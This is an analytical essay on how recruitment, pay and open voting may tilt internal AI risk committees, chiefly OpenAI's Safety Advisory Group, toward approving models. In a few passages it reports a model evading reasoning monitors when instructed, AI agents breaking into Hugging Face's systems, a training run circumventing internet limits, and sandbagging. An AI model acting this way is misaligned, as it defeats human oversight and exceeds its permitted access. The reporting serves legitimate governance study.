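# How recruitment, pay and open voting affect internal AI risk review

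## Who reviews AI risk inside the companies, and how members are chosen

Before a leading AI company trains, uses or releases a new model, people inside the company judge whether its dangers are low enough to go ahead. A group that does this is called a risk review committee, and its members are mostly the company's own staff or directors. They look for dangers much more serious than wrong answers or offensive text. For example, a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, or it might break into well-defended computer systems without a person guiding it.

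One argument about these committees is that they approve too readily, for reasons that have little to do with the evidence: members are invited to join, the company pays them well, and their colleagues and superiors can see how each of them judged. Whether this is right depends partly on how the committees are set up and run, and public information about that is incomplete. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published enough of its procedure to trace a model's review nearly from start to finish.

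### From evaluation to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that might lead to such harm: biological and chemical work, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (a model speeding up AI research). For each, it has set in advance two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require the company to add safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

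GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case for tracing how internal review works. It was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity, so its reviewers had a real decision to make.

Review starts with automated tests of every covered model. Each test has a preset score that signals the model may have crossed the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra and was pausing any internal work with the model that did not meet new security rules. Further testing followed. In one exercise, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, staff set Astra to attack a widely used browser without expert help. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned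 out to lack some of the production defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. An outside security firm, Irregular, ran Astra on 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The results were mixed, so someone had to weigh them. OpenAI rated the model Critical, which is the cautious interpretation.

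In biology, OpenAI had room for judgement in setting the test thresholds. It introduced three new tests of Critical ability, wrote that a threshold was difficult to set for each, and chose preliminary ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell below the thresholds on all three, and on a fourth, older test. OpenAI concluded that the model did not need Critical safeguards for biology. That may well be correct, but it depends on thresholds that OpenAI set for its own model.

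The test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI staff that reviews evidence on a model and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The SAG can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks on the model by human experts. In doubtful cases, it also decides whether a model falls under the framework.

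Where a model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could come about, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work, and the residual risk that remains with them in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a good deal of reassuring evidence about Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built tests that tempted a model to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. With production safeguards off, Sol gave in to the temptation in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors reading that reasoning when testers told it to.

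Once it has both reports, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI wants any further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible management, but anyone with doubts can also infer from it which kind of objection is welcome.

The recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) are not binding. They go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to accept the residual risk and whether to go ahead. It can also decide without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" (the framework's term). The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee, oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. It can call for reports and review a decision,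 and the board may reverse it.

Astra went through this process. OpenAI writes in the system card that the internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and then leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Outsiders cannot tell from that whether anyone on the SAG disagreed. The framework lets employees request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material.

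### Who picks the reviewers at OpenAI

An appendix to the framework covers appointments in a few lines. Leadership appoints the members of the SAG and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to keep experience in the group while bringing in fresh perspectives. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the company expects the role to rotate.

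The chief executive, or the chief executive's delegate, picks the SAG members who advise on the chief executive's decisions, picks the person who settles disagreements among them, and a year later chooses who stays. Every member is therefore co-opted, in the sense of owing the seat to the person whose decisions the committee reviews. The rules alone are not evidence that any member has ever altered a judgement to keep a seat.

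The chair's power also means that the SAG may not need to vote. The framework would allow a chair to take a show of hands, ask each member for a view, or listen to the discussion and then decide alone. It contains no quorum, no majority rule and no procedure for recording dissent.

It also does not list the members. When the framework came out in April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had led the group for about two months. A company spokesperson credited Agarwal with "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary. A one-year term would have come up for renewal in early 2026.

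A committee also depends on the people who write the reports it reads. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denied. Both sides agree that biological risk and cybersecurity have separate leaders, and OpenAI added that they report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If the SAG now receives the evidence in separate pieces, it has to do more of the work of combining them into an overall picture.

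The SSC is now further from the chief executive than the SAG is, but its first members, in May 2024, included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior staff, according to Obsolete. That September, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and board member, would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer on it. The company has declined to comment on why he left.

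The SSC is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. Kolter still chairs it. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his government job he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is a non-voting observer on the operating company's board. In the announcement, Christiano called alignment "a difficult technical problem", and the Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He too was appointed by invitation, so invitations can go to people with a record of worrying about AI risk, and anyone who relies on the invitation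 argument has to account for cases like his.

Nothing OpenAI has published since April 2025 changes how the SAG gets its members. The main new document is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It makes the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing these risks for EU purposes, and refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance. OpenAI (2026) published the new framework in May and described the older one as still the foundation of its approach.

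OpenAI has indicated that it will revise the framework, but until a new version appears, the April 2025 rules are the ones to go by. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of having reached that level, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised that the framework would evolve to bring new safeguards together across training and deployment. The announcement two weeks later that Astra was Critical and ready for release cites no new version. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants before a major training run continues.

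### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other companies also have written frameworks, which they revise often. What follows is how the documents stood in 2025.

Anthropic relied on two officers where OpenAI has a committee. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, made the final determination. In October 2024 the company gave that post to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder. If the two decided to go ahead, they shared the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward. The Trust is a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose their own successors and can elect a majority of the board. Unlike members of the SAG, its trustees therefore do not owe their seats to the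 chief executive, but they learned of a decision only after the two officers had made it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left it to "appropriate" corporate bodies to approve a response plan when a model neared a dangerous level of ability. Its examples were the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. The framework had no rule on who appoints the members of these bodies.

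Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework gave the final decision to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, who received the risk assessment with a recommendation. Meta's Frontier AI Framework gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. In both cases managers made the decision, and any committee below them was advisory.

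| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Does it vote? | Named votes? | Totals published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | Leadership: the chief executive or a delegate | OpenAI, as employer | Not public; the chair can decide | Not public | No |
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the Foundation's board; selection rule not public | Not stated in OpenAI's frameworks | Not public | Not public | No |
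| Anthropic, chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No rule in the policy for the officer | Anthropic, as employer | Two officers decide together | Deciders known by office | Does not apply |
| Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Not stated in the policy | Not public | Not public | No |
| Google DeepMind, safety councils | Not public | Google, for staff members | Not public | Not public | No |
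| Microsoft, executive officers or delegates | Not public | Microsoft, as employer | Not public | Not public | No |
| Meta, leadership team | Not public | Meta, as employer | Not public | Not public | No |

OpenAI has put its rules for appointing members in writing, and Anthropic has done so in part. On pay, the frameworks establish only that most reviewers are employees. Outsiders cannot look up whether members are paid extra for serving, or whether a harsh verdict has ever lost someone a bonus. Voting rules are mostly not public at any of the companies, so the third part of the argument, that colleagues and superiors can see how each member judged, is an inference. It is a fair guess for a small group who discuss a model in one room and report to a chair, but nobody has documented it.

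### What would count as a tilt

A committee may vote by name, so that colleagues or superiors can see who voted which way, or by secret ballot, which reveals only the totals. Members may vote one after another, with later voters hearing the earlier votes, or all at once. A junior member with doubts faces the most pressure to conform in a sequential named vote where the most senior person goes first, and the least in a simultaneous secret ballot. Conforming means changing one's stated judgement to match the group's, whether or not one is persuaded.

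A minority objection is a reason against approval held by too few members to block it. No number of SAG members can block a release, so by this definition every objection raised there is a minority objection. Its effect depends on whether the chair passes it on and whether leadership listens.

A committee has a tilt toward approval if it approves a larger share of models than it would if every member had all the evidence, including colleagues' doubts, and could answer anonymously. If *A* is the share it approves and *J* is the share it would approve under those conditions, the tilt is *A* − *J* when that difference is above zero.

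A committee that approves 97 out of 100 models has no tilt if its members, asked in private with all the relevant information, would have approved the same 97. A committee that approves only 60 out of 100 looks strict, but it has a tilt of ten percentage points if its members would have approved 50 under the same conditions.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of how rigorous the reviews are. Most models may be safe enough to approve. Companies also keep adding safeguards until a model passes, so a review can change a model a great deal and still end in approval. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it added safeguards.

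The two adjectives in the definition cover different failures. One is a member voting to approve a model they privately think is too dangerous. The other is a committee being biased even though every member votes sincerely. If the only person who noticed a flaw in the tests keeps quiet, for example, the others approve the model in good faith on weaker evidence than they could have had.

Leniency can also come from the choice of members. If a chief executive fills a committee with people who see little danger, they will approve a great deal, and their votes will match what they think. This does not count as tilt under the definition, but the model is still released. The argument about invitation has to cover both the possibility that invited members feel they owe something and the possibility that people who would have objected were never invited.

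## The case that these committees are tilted toward approval

The argument is that an AI company's internal review committee approves too much even if everyone involved is honest and wants to avoid a disaster. First, the invitation process excludes likely objectors. Pay and equity then give the remaining members a financial reason not to object. Finally, named votes stop some of those who still disagree from saying so.

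### Invitation, pay and named votes

A chief executive can tilt a safety committee toward approval without meaning to, just by choosing good colleagues. Most managers want members who know the models well, get on with the product teams and raise concerns constructively, and an employee who opposed the last two launches will look worse on most of those counts. The strongest objectors, who think nobody should build such models, are mostly unavailable because they never applied for a job at the company or have left. One-year terms, like those on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), let the chief executive choose again every year.

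Committees also lose objectors to resignation. In June 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned because the company had announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) adds that Axon later announced a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. Serving on a company's board had plainly not made these nine members docile, but their resignations left the company to set up the next group without them.

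In this argument, a reviewer earns the same salary whatever the verdict, but an employee who holds up a launch may lose a promotion, a reappointment or the goodwill of colleagues who spent months on the model. Equity also gives employees a financial stake in the launch. That equity may soon be easier to sell, since Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares. Approving a model is much less risky for a committee member than delaying it. The member loses nothing if the model turns out to be safe, and if it turns out to be dangerous, the harm falls mostly on strangers and the whole committee shares the blame.

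These pressures could well sway a member who is 55% sure that a model is too dangerous, and a company needs a committee mainly for close cases like that. They are unlikely to sway a member who is certain that the model will kill thousands of people.

Some members will still object, and in a named vote they have to do so in front of people who want to launch, perhaps including their own manager. The usual evidence that this is hard comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which some people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing others do so. A member with a half-formed worry has another reason to keep quiet, because somebody will ask for evidence. In a secret ballot, that member could vote no without explaining why.

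The steps compound because each one reduces the objections left by the earlier ones. Suppose 40 out of 100 possible members would object to a certain model, and selection lowers this to 30. If pay leads a fifth of those to drop their objections, 24 are left. If two fifths of the 24 keep quiet in a named vote, about 14 speak up. Objections have fallen by almost two thirds, though no single step removed more than two fifths of those remaining.

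The effect of pay also depends partly on whether votes are named. A company cannot punish a member for objecting if it does not know who objected, so a secret ballot would reduce the fear of losing a promotion as well as the embarrassment of disagreeing in public. It would not change the incentive from equity, because a delay that lowers the share price costs every shareholder the same amount per share, however they voted.

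A committee can tilt toward approval without anyone acting in bad faith. The chief executive picks capable people. One member is unsure but gives the safety team the benefit of the doubt, and another keeps quiet on the assumption that a better-informed colleague would have spoken up. All of them can believe that the review worked. The integrity of the people involved therefore does not refute the argument, and the argument is hard to confirm by asking them, because they may not have noticed anything.

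### Seven members, four objections

The numbers in the following example are assumed. They show how the steps combine, and they are not estimates for any company.

A committee has seven members who vote independently, and four objections block approval. Each member objects with probability *p*. The committee approves if there are three objections or fewer, and the chance of that is a binomial sum:

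*P*(approval) = (1 − *p*)⁷ + 7*p*(1 − *p*)⁶ + 21*p*²(1 − *p*)⁵ + 35*p*³(1 − *p*)⁴

The four terms are the chances of zero, one, two and three objections. The numbers 7, 21 and 35 are how many ways there are to pick one, two or three objectors from seven people. With *p* = 0.40 the terms are 0.028, 0.131, 0.261 and 0.290, which add up to 0.71.

| Stage | Chance that each member objects | Chance of approval | Chance of at least one recorded objection |
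|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of the three steps | 0.40 | 71% | 97% |
| Selection lowers the chance of objecting | 0.30 | 87% | 92% |
| Pay makes a fifth of objectors give way | 0.24 | 94% | 85% |
| Two fifths of the rest stay silent in a named vote | 0.144 | 99% | 66% |

Each member's chance of objecting falls by less than a factor of three, but the committee's chance of blocking the model falls by a factor of more than 25, from 29% to about 1%. A block needs four members to object at once, so a moderate drop in each member's willingness to object makes a block much less likely.

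The result does not depend much on the exact fractions. If selection only lowers the probability that a member objects to 0.35, a tenth of objectors give in because of pay, and a fifth of the rest keep quiet, the chance of approval still rises from 71% to 93%.

Only part of the rise in the table is tilt as defined earlier. The increase from 71% to 87% comes from who sits on the committee, and those members vote according to their own views. The increase from 87% to 99%, about 12 percentage points, is tilt if pay changes what members are willing to say. If pay changes what they believe, they would give the same answer anonymously, and this increase isn't tilt either.

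For OpenAI, the last column matters more than the approval rate, because the SAG cannot block a release but can make sure that leadership hears an objection. In the example, the share of reviews in which nobody objects rises from 3% to 34%.

The example's weak point is that it applies the same fractions to every model. If a model were so alarming that each member would object with probability 0.80 before any of the three steps, the same reductions would raise the chance of approval from 3% to 89%. That is hard to believe, because people presumably speak up more readily when the danger is obvious. The three steps also make little difference when hardly anyone has doubts. If each member would object with probability 0.10, the committee approves 99.7% of the time even without them. The argument works best for models on which sensible reviewers would disagree.

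### When members influence one another

Real committee members talk to each other, so their votes are not independent. In the extreme case, all seven copy whoever speaks first. If that person objects with probability 0.144, the committee blocks the model 14% of the time, compared with 1% when members vote independently, so imitation alone does not favour approval. But the chance that anyone records an objection falls from 66% to 14%, and leadership sees either seven approvals or seven objections. Either result looks like much stronger evidence than the one person's opinion it reflects.

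The direction then depends on who goes first. If a chair who objects to one model in twenty goes first, the committee objects to one in twenty, whatever the other six members think. Imitation therefore tilts the committee toward approval only if the people whom others copy are keener to launch than the rest. That is plausible where leadership appoints the chair, but it does not follow from the mathematics.

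Members can also stay silent because they expect others to. Under the four-objection rule, one member's objection changes the result only if exactly three of the other six also object. That happens 28% of the time when each of the six objects with probability 0.40, but less than 4% of the time when the probability is 0.144. A member who expects the others to keep quiet would therefore face the full consequences of objecting with almost no chance of changing the outcome. An early objection from someone else can reverse this by showing doubters that they are not alone.

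### Why adding members may not help

An obvious remedy is a larger committee. The classic argument for it is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each member of a group independently gets it right with the same probability, above one half. If the number of members is odd, so that votes can't tie, a majority vote is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of seven members is right 71% of the time, and one of 101 members about 98%. Larger groups do better because independent mistakes mostly cancel out.

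When each member's chance of being right is below one half, the theorem implies that adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. Shared incentives can lower members' chances that far. Suppose that a model is too dangerous to release, and that each member would object with probability 0.60. The three reductions in the table would lower this to 0.216. One such member deciding alone would stop the model 22% of the time, a committee of seven 4% of the time, and a committee of 21 about 0.2% of the time. The added members have the same employer, hold the same shares and vote in front of the same colleagues, so their errors push the vote in the same direction.

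Shared errors harm the committee's decisions even if nobody feels any pressure. All the members of the SAG read the same Capabilities Report, and if the tests behind it missed a danger, the members may all miss it too. If one report in five misleads everyone who relies on it, the committee will be wrong at least one time in five, however many members it has. A new member helps much more if they know something the others do not, for instance from running separate tests or working in another dangerous industry.

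### Who argues this about AI companies

David Robinson noticed a lack of that outside experience at OpenAI, where he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 explaining his resignation, he wrote that in three and a half years there he had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague who had worked on preventing plane crashes, nuclear meltdowns or financial collapse. The fullest retelling of the essay is in Chinese, in 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

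Robinson criticized the company's culture more than its rules. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and fixes them, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), citing TechCrunch, quotes him as writing that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He also wrote that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, but a model in training still got around the limits on its internet access. The monitor alerted staff but didn't shut the model down, although it was designed to. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

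His remedy was to run AI companies like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. He also wanted a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger systems, partly because models may already be able to detect when someone is testing them.

In an essay quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Robinson described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He thought they were not careful enough because the company rushes from one launch to the next. As the press reported it, the essay fits the three-step argument's premise that nobody acts in bad faith, but gives a different cause. Members who have too little time to study a report may approve too much even if they can speak freely, and a secret ballot would not give them more time.

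Robinson's remark about his colleagues' backgrounds comes closest to addressing the invitation step, but it concerns the people OpenAI hires and the expertise they lack. A committee could be full of strong objectors and still have nobody who has run a reactor. In Condorcet's terms, that missing expertise is a case of shared error. Robinson also concluded that the pressure for safety has to come from outside the company. Someone worried about pay would probably agree, but the published accounts do not say that pay was his reason.

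爱范儿 collected readers' comments from X and Hacker News, including a demand that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have cashed in. The commenters meant this as an attack on people like Robinson. But if employees speak out once they have their money, that is a reason to worry about those still waiting for theirs, who may be sitting on the committees. One of Robinson's defenders came close to this point, writing that people without money do not dare to tell the truth. These anonymous comments are evidence of what people suspect, not of how any reviewer behaved.

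OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Constantin also reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. So a review at OpenAI can block a launch. A tilt toward approval would still be likely to cause more trouble when test results are ambiguous than when a model fails outright.

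Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) come closer to the claim about pay in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. They criticise the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. They argue that under self-policing, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". They note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced it. They also note that OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after its president signed the accord. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute.

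The three critics claim that safety staff can lose their jobs for sharing information with outsiders. They do not discuss how companies pick reviewers or how committees vote. Applying their claim to a risk review committee, where members speak only to colleagues, requires an inference. The inference is reasonable, since a reviewer who has just watched colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful in the next meeting.

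Schuett and colleagues made a more general version of the point in 2023. They write that employees might not report misconduct because loyalty conflicts with their values or because they fear the consequences. Their hypothetical example is an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw while the research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The three-step argument does not require a threat nearly this blunt. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted place to take such concerns, at least if it is independent of management.

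Two resignations from February 2026 give the argument weaker support. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI warning that it was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", Tech Brew (2026) reported. Hitzig was writing about advertising in ChatGPT, and the incentive she described is the company's revenue, which need not affect what an individual reviewer earns, so her warning is not direct evidence for the pay step. The same week Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", in a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Invitation, pay or named votes could each explain that difficulty, but so could haste, which is Robinson's explanation.

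In the published accounts, none of these critics describes a committee vote, so the step about named votes remains an inference.

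## The case for invited, well-paid members who vote by name

Companies have ordinary reasons for inviting their reviewers, paying them well and letting colleagues see how each of them votes. A defender of these practices can concede that they make the committee somewhat less independent, but argue that the gains in expertise and effort outweigh that loss. Another view is that the dispute hardly matters, because the committee doesn't decide anything.

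### Expertise, outside options and answering for mistakes

Few people can judge whether a model's attack on a test browser would also work on the official release. Many who can judge this already work at the companies, and much of the evidence is secret. A lottery among staff would mostly pick people who cannot follow the reports, and an election would favour well-known people. Someone has to find the experts, and leadership has a good idea who they are.

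Whether inviting experts is defensible depends on how lenient invitation makes them. Suppose an employee picked by lot reaches the right verdict on 60% of models and an invited expert on 75%, but the expert drops a fifth of all objections to avoid conflict. Both then object to a dangerous model 60% of the time, but the employee wrongly objects to a safe one 40% of the time and the expert only 20%. The expert is the better reviewer despite the dropped objections. If the expert drops half of all objections, however, the chance of objecting to a dangerous model falls to about 38%, and the employee is better at catching dangerous models.

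A company that paid badly would struggle to hire sought-after specialists, who may have little to lose by objecting. If they lose the job, they lose only the difference between its salary and what another employer would pay. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, are examples of such specialists. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they mention earlier work at Anthropic, at the British government's AI Security Institute and at Apollo Research, which studies misaligned behaviour in AI models. Years of high pay also leave reviewers with savings to fall back on. But reviewers have more to lose by objecting if their company pays far above the market, so good pay protects their independence only if other employers pay about as much.

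Members who vote by name may have to defend their votes to colleagues, which gives them a reason to read the safeguards report before the meeting. If the model later causes harm, the company can ask the people who approved it what they missed. In a secret ballot, nobody can tell a member who skimmed the report from one who spent a weekend checking it. Leadership can also ask a named objector which test to run again, which it can't do when the objection is anonymous.

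### What the models of voting assume

Economists have formalized some of these arguments. *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (Gersbach and Hahn, 2011) models a committee whose members can work to improve their judgement and want to be reappointed. Whoever appoints them learns the right answer after the vote and then decides whom to keep. The appointer judges each member by their own vote if voting is open, but only by the committee's decision if voting is secret.

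Let *p*(*e*) be a member's chance of being right after effort *e*, and *p*′(*e*) the gain from a little more effort. *B* is the value of a term on the committee, including wages and prestige, and *δ* is the weight the member puts on the next term. Members work until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

Open votes: *δB* × *p*′(*e*) = 1

Secret votes: *χδB* × *p*′(*e*) = 1

The only difference is *χ*, the chance that one member's vote decides the outcome. In a committee of seven whose members are each right 60% of the time, *χ* is 28%, calculated as in the earlier seven-member example. Extra work then earns a member only 28% as much under secret voting as under open voting. If accuracy rises with the square root of effort, a member voting in secret does less than a tenth as much work. Under secrecy, members of larger committees also work less, since each vote is less likely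 to decide the outcome.

The same equations support good pay. A higher *B* makes the seat more worth keeping, so members work harder to keep it.

All this depends on the appointer wanting correct decisions and finding out in time which ones were correct, and neither is safe to assume for AI. The SAG's members serve for one year, and a model that is too dangerous may well cause no catastrophe in that time. If the committee blocks a model, nobody may ever learn whether it would have done harm. Gersbach and Hahn find that when the truth stays hidden, the appointer would keep members who sided with the majority and dismiss the rest. They still favour open votes, because members would make the least possible effort under secrecy. But making reappointment depend on agreeing with the majority is close to what critics of named votes fear. And if the appointer simply prefers approvals, a more valuable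 seat gives members a stronger reason to approve.

Another argument for open voting is that it encourages members to share what they know before they vote. *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2014) models directors who each know something relevant, can share it at some disadvantage to themselves, and dislike voting against the rest. In her example, the manager wants a merger. In a secret ballot, a director with bad news about the merger can vote no without telling anyone why. In an open ballot, that director risks being the only one against and suffering for it later, and so has a strong reason to persuade colleagues beforehand. Pressure to conform can therefore improve the decision, but if there is no discussion before the vote, it only does harm.

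A simplified version, which is not Malenko's own, shows when this works. Suppose one member knows of a flaw in the safeguards, and one vote alone will not change the result. Let *c* be the burden of raising the flaw, in time and awkwardness, *q* the chance that raising it persuades the others, and *v* the value to the member of stopping the model. In a secret ballot the member can vote no without penalty, so speaks up only if *qv* > *c*. In a named vote, a member who keeps quiet must either vote no alone and take the penalty, or vote yes against their own judgement. If *m* is the smaller of those two burdens, the member speaks up when *q*(*v* + *m*) > *c*.

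Suppose *q* = ½, *v* = 4 and *c* = 3. In a secret ballot the member stays quiet, because 2 is less than 3. In a named vote with a penalty of 10, a member whose discomfort at voting dishonestly is 6 speaks up, because 5 is more than 3. A member whose discomfort is only 1 stays quiet and votes yes, but would have voted no in a secret ballot. Named votes thus bring out objections from members who strongly dislike voting dishonestly, but lose objections from those who mind less. They also help less if the company punishes people for raising a problem at all, which increases *c*. Malenko notes that directors who talk outside meetings may face retaliation from the manager.

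The two models lead to different conclusions about discussion. In Gersbach and Hahn's model, members who vote openly have no incentive to share what they know, since a colleague's mistake makes them look good by comparison. Members who vote secretly share the credit and the blame, so they may do better to pool their information. Malenko assumes that directors are afraid of standing alone, while Gersbach and Hahn assume that members want to look better than their colleagues. An AI company's reviewers could easily have both motives.

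In *Decision making in committees*, Levy (2007) finds that the effect of secret voting depends on the voting rule. Members who vote secretly lean towards the outcome the rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often. A secret ballot might therefore make an AI review committee more cautious if release needed a large majority, and more lenient if blocking a release needed one.

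Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023), in *Public Versus Secret Voting in Committees*, conclude that public voting gives better decisions when members' biases are large, and secret voting when they are small. In their model, then, the concern that equity has badly biased the reviewers is an argument for public votes rather than against them. But a vote that only colleagues and the chief executive can see is not public in the relevant sense, because that audience may share the bias.

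Kellogg Insight's *Happy Voters or Happy Outcomes?* describes the work of Ronen Gradwohl, who is more favourable to secrecy. He writes that it "often performs just as well as open voting in terms of correctness" and leaves members better off. Theory alone does not settle the matter, and experiments such as the one in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* test how people behave.

Malenko's work also offers some support for including insiders. In her model, a director with a stronger personal interest has more reason to present evidence, because colleagues will take silence as a sign that there isn't any. A board that mixes people with opposing interests can therefore discuss a takeover better than a fully independent one. An equivalent committee at an AI company would include both a product manager who wants to launch and a known sceptic who does not. An invitation system can produce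 that mix, but only if the chief executive invites the sceptic.

### Power outside the committee

These measures matter little if someone else makes the real decision. The SAG only advises, and leadership can proceed without it. By the time members give their views, other people have chosen the tests, written up the results and set a launch date. Astra was released less than four weeks after OpenAI's cyber warning in August. A committee with a week to read a long report may approve whatever the report recommends, regardless of the voting method.

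The framework also sets capability thresholds and mandatory safeguards only for dangers that meet five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure the danger and that existing tools could not already cause it. Sandbagging, where a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, is on a separate list of research topics that have no thresholds. A member who worries mainly about something on that list has a weaker basis for objecting than one who can point to a failed test.

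The SAG itself has some of this power. It reviews and approves the threat models, which describe how severe harm could happen and which OpenAI uses to derive its thresholds. It can also recommend changes to the framework in response to new research findings. A frank objection at that stage might affect every later AI model, and it would come before any launch depended on it.

If leadership can overrule a committee, even perfectly frank advice affects the outcome only if it changes leadership's mind. Suppose leadership initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is too dangerous. Its seven advisers judge independently, and each privately objects with probability 0.6 if the model is too dangerous and 0.2 if it is not. The table shows the probability that leadership should assign to danger after hearing them, by Bayes' rule, both when they all speak freely and when those with objections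 voice them only a third of the time.

| Objections voiced | Chance of danger if all speak freely | Chance of danger if a third of objections come out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 12% |
| 2 | 3% | 32% |
| 3 | 16% | 62% |
| 4 | 53% | 85% |

If leadership stops any model it judges more likely than not to be dangerous, it needs four objections from a frank committee to stop one. A dangerous model will draw at least that many 71% of the time. If members hold back and leadership does not realise it, that chance falls to 3%. Leadership would also take seven approvals as near proof of safety, when the true risk is about forty times higher than it thinks. If leadership knew how much members held back, it could act on three objections instead of four, but it would still stop only 15% of dangerous models because it cannot recover the information members withheld.

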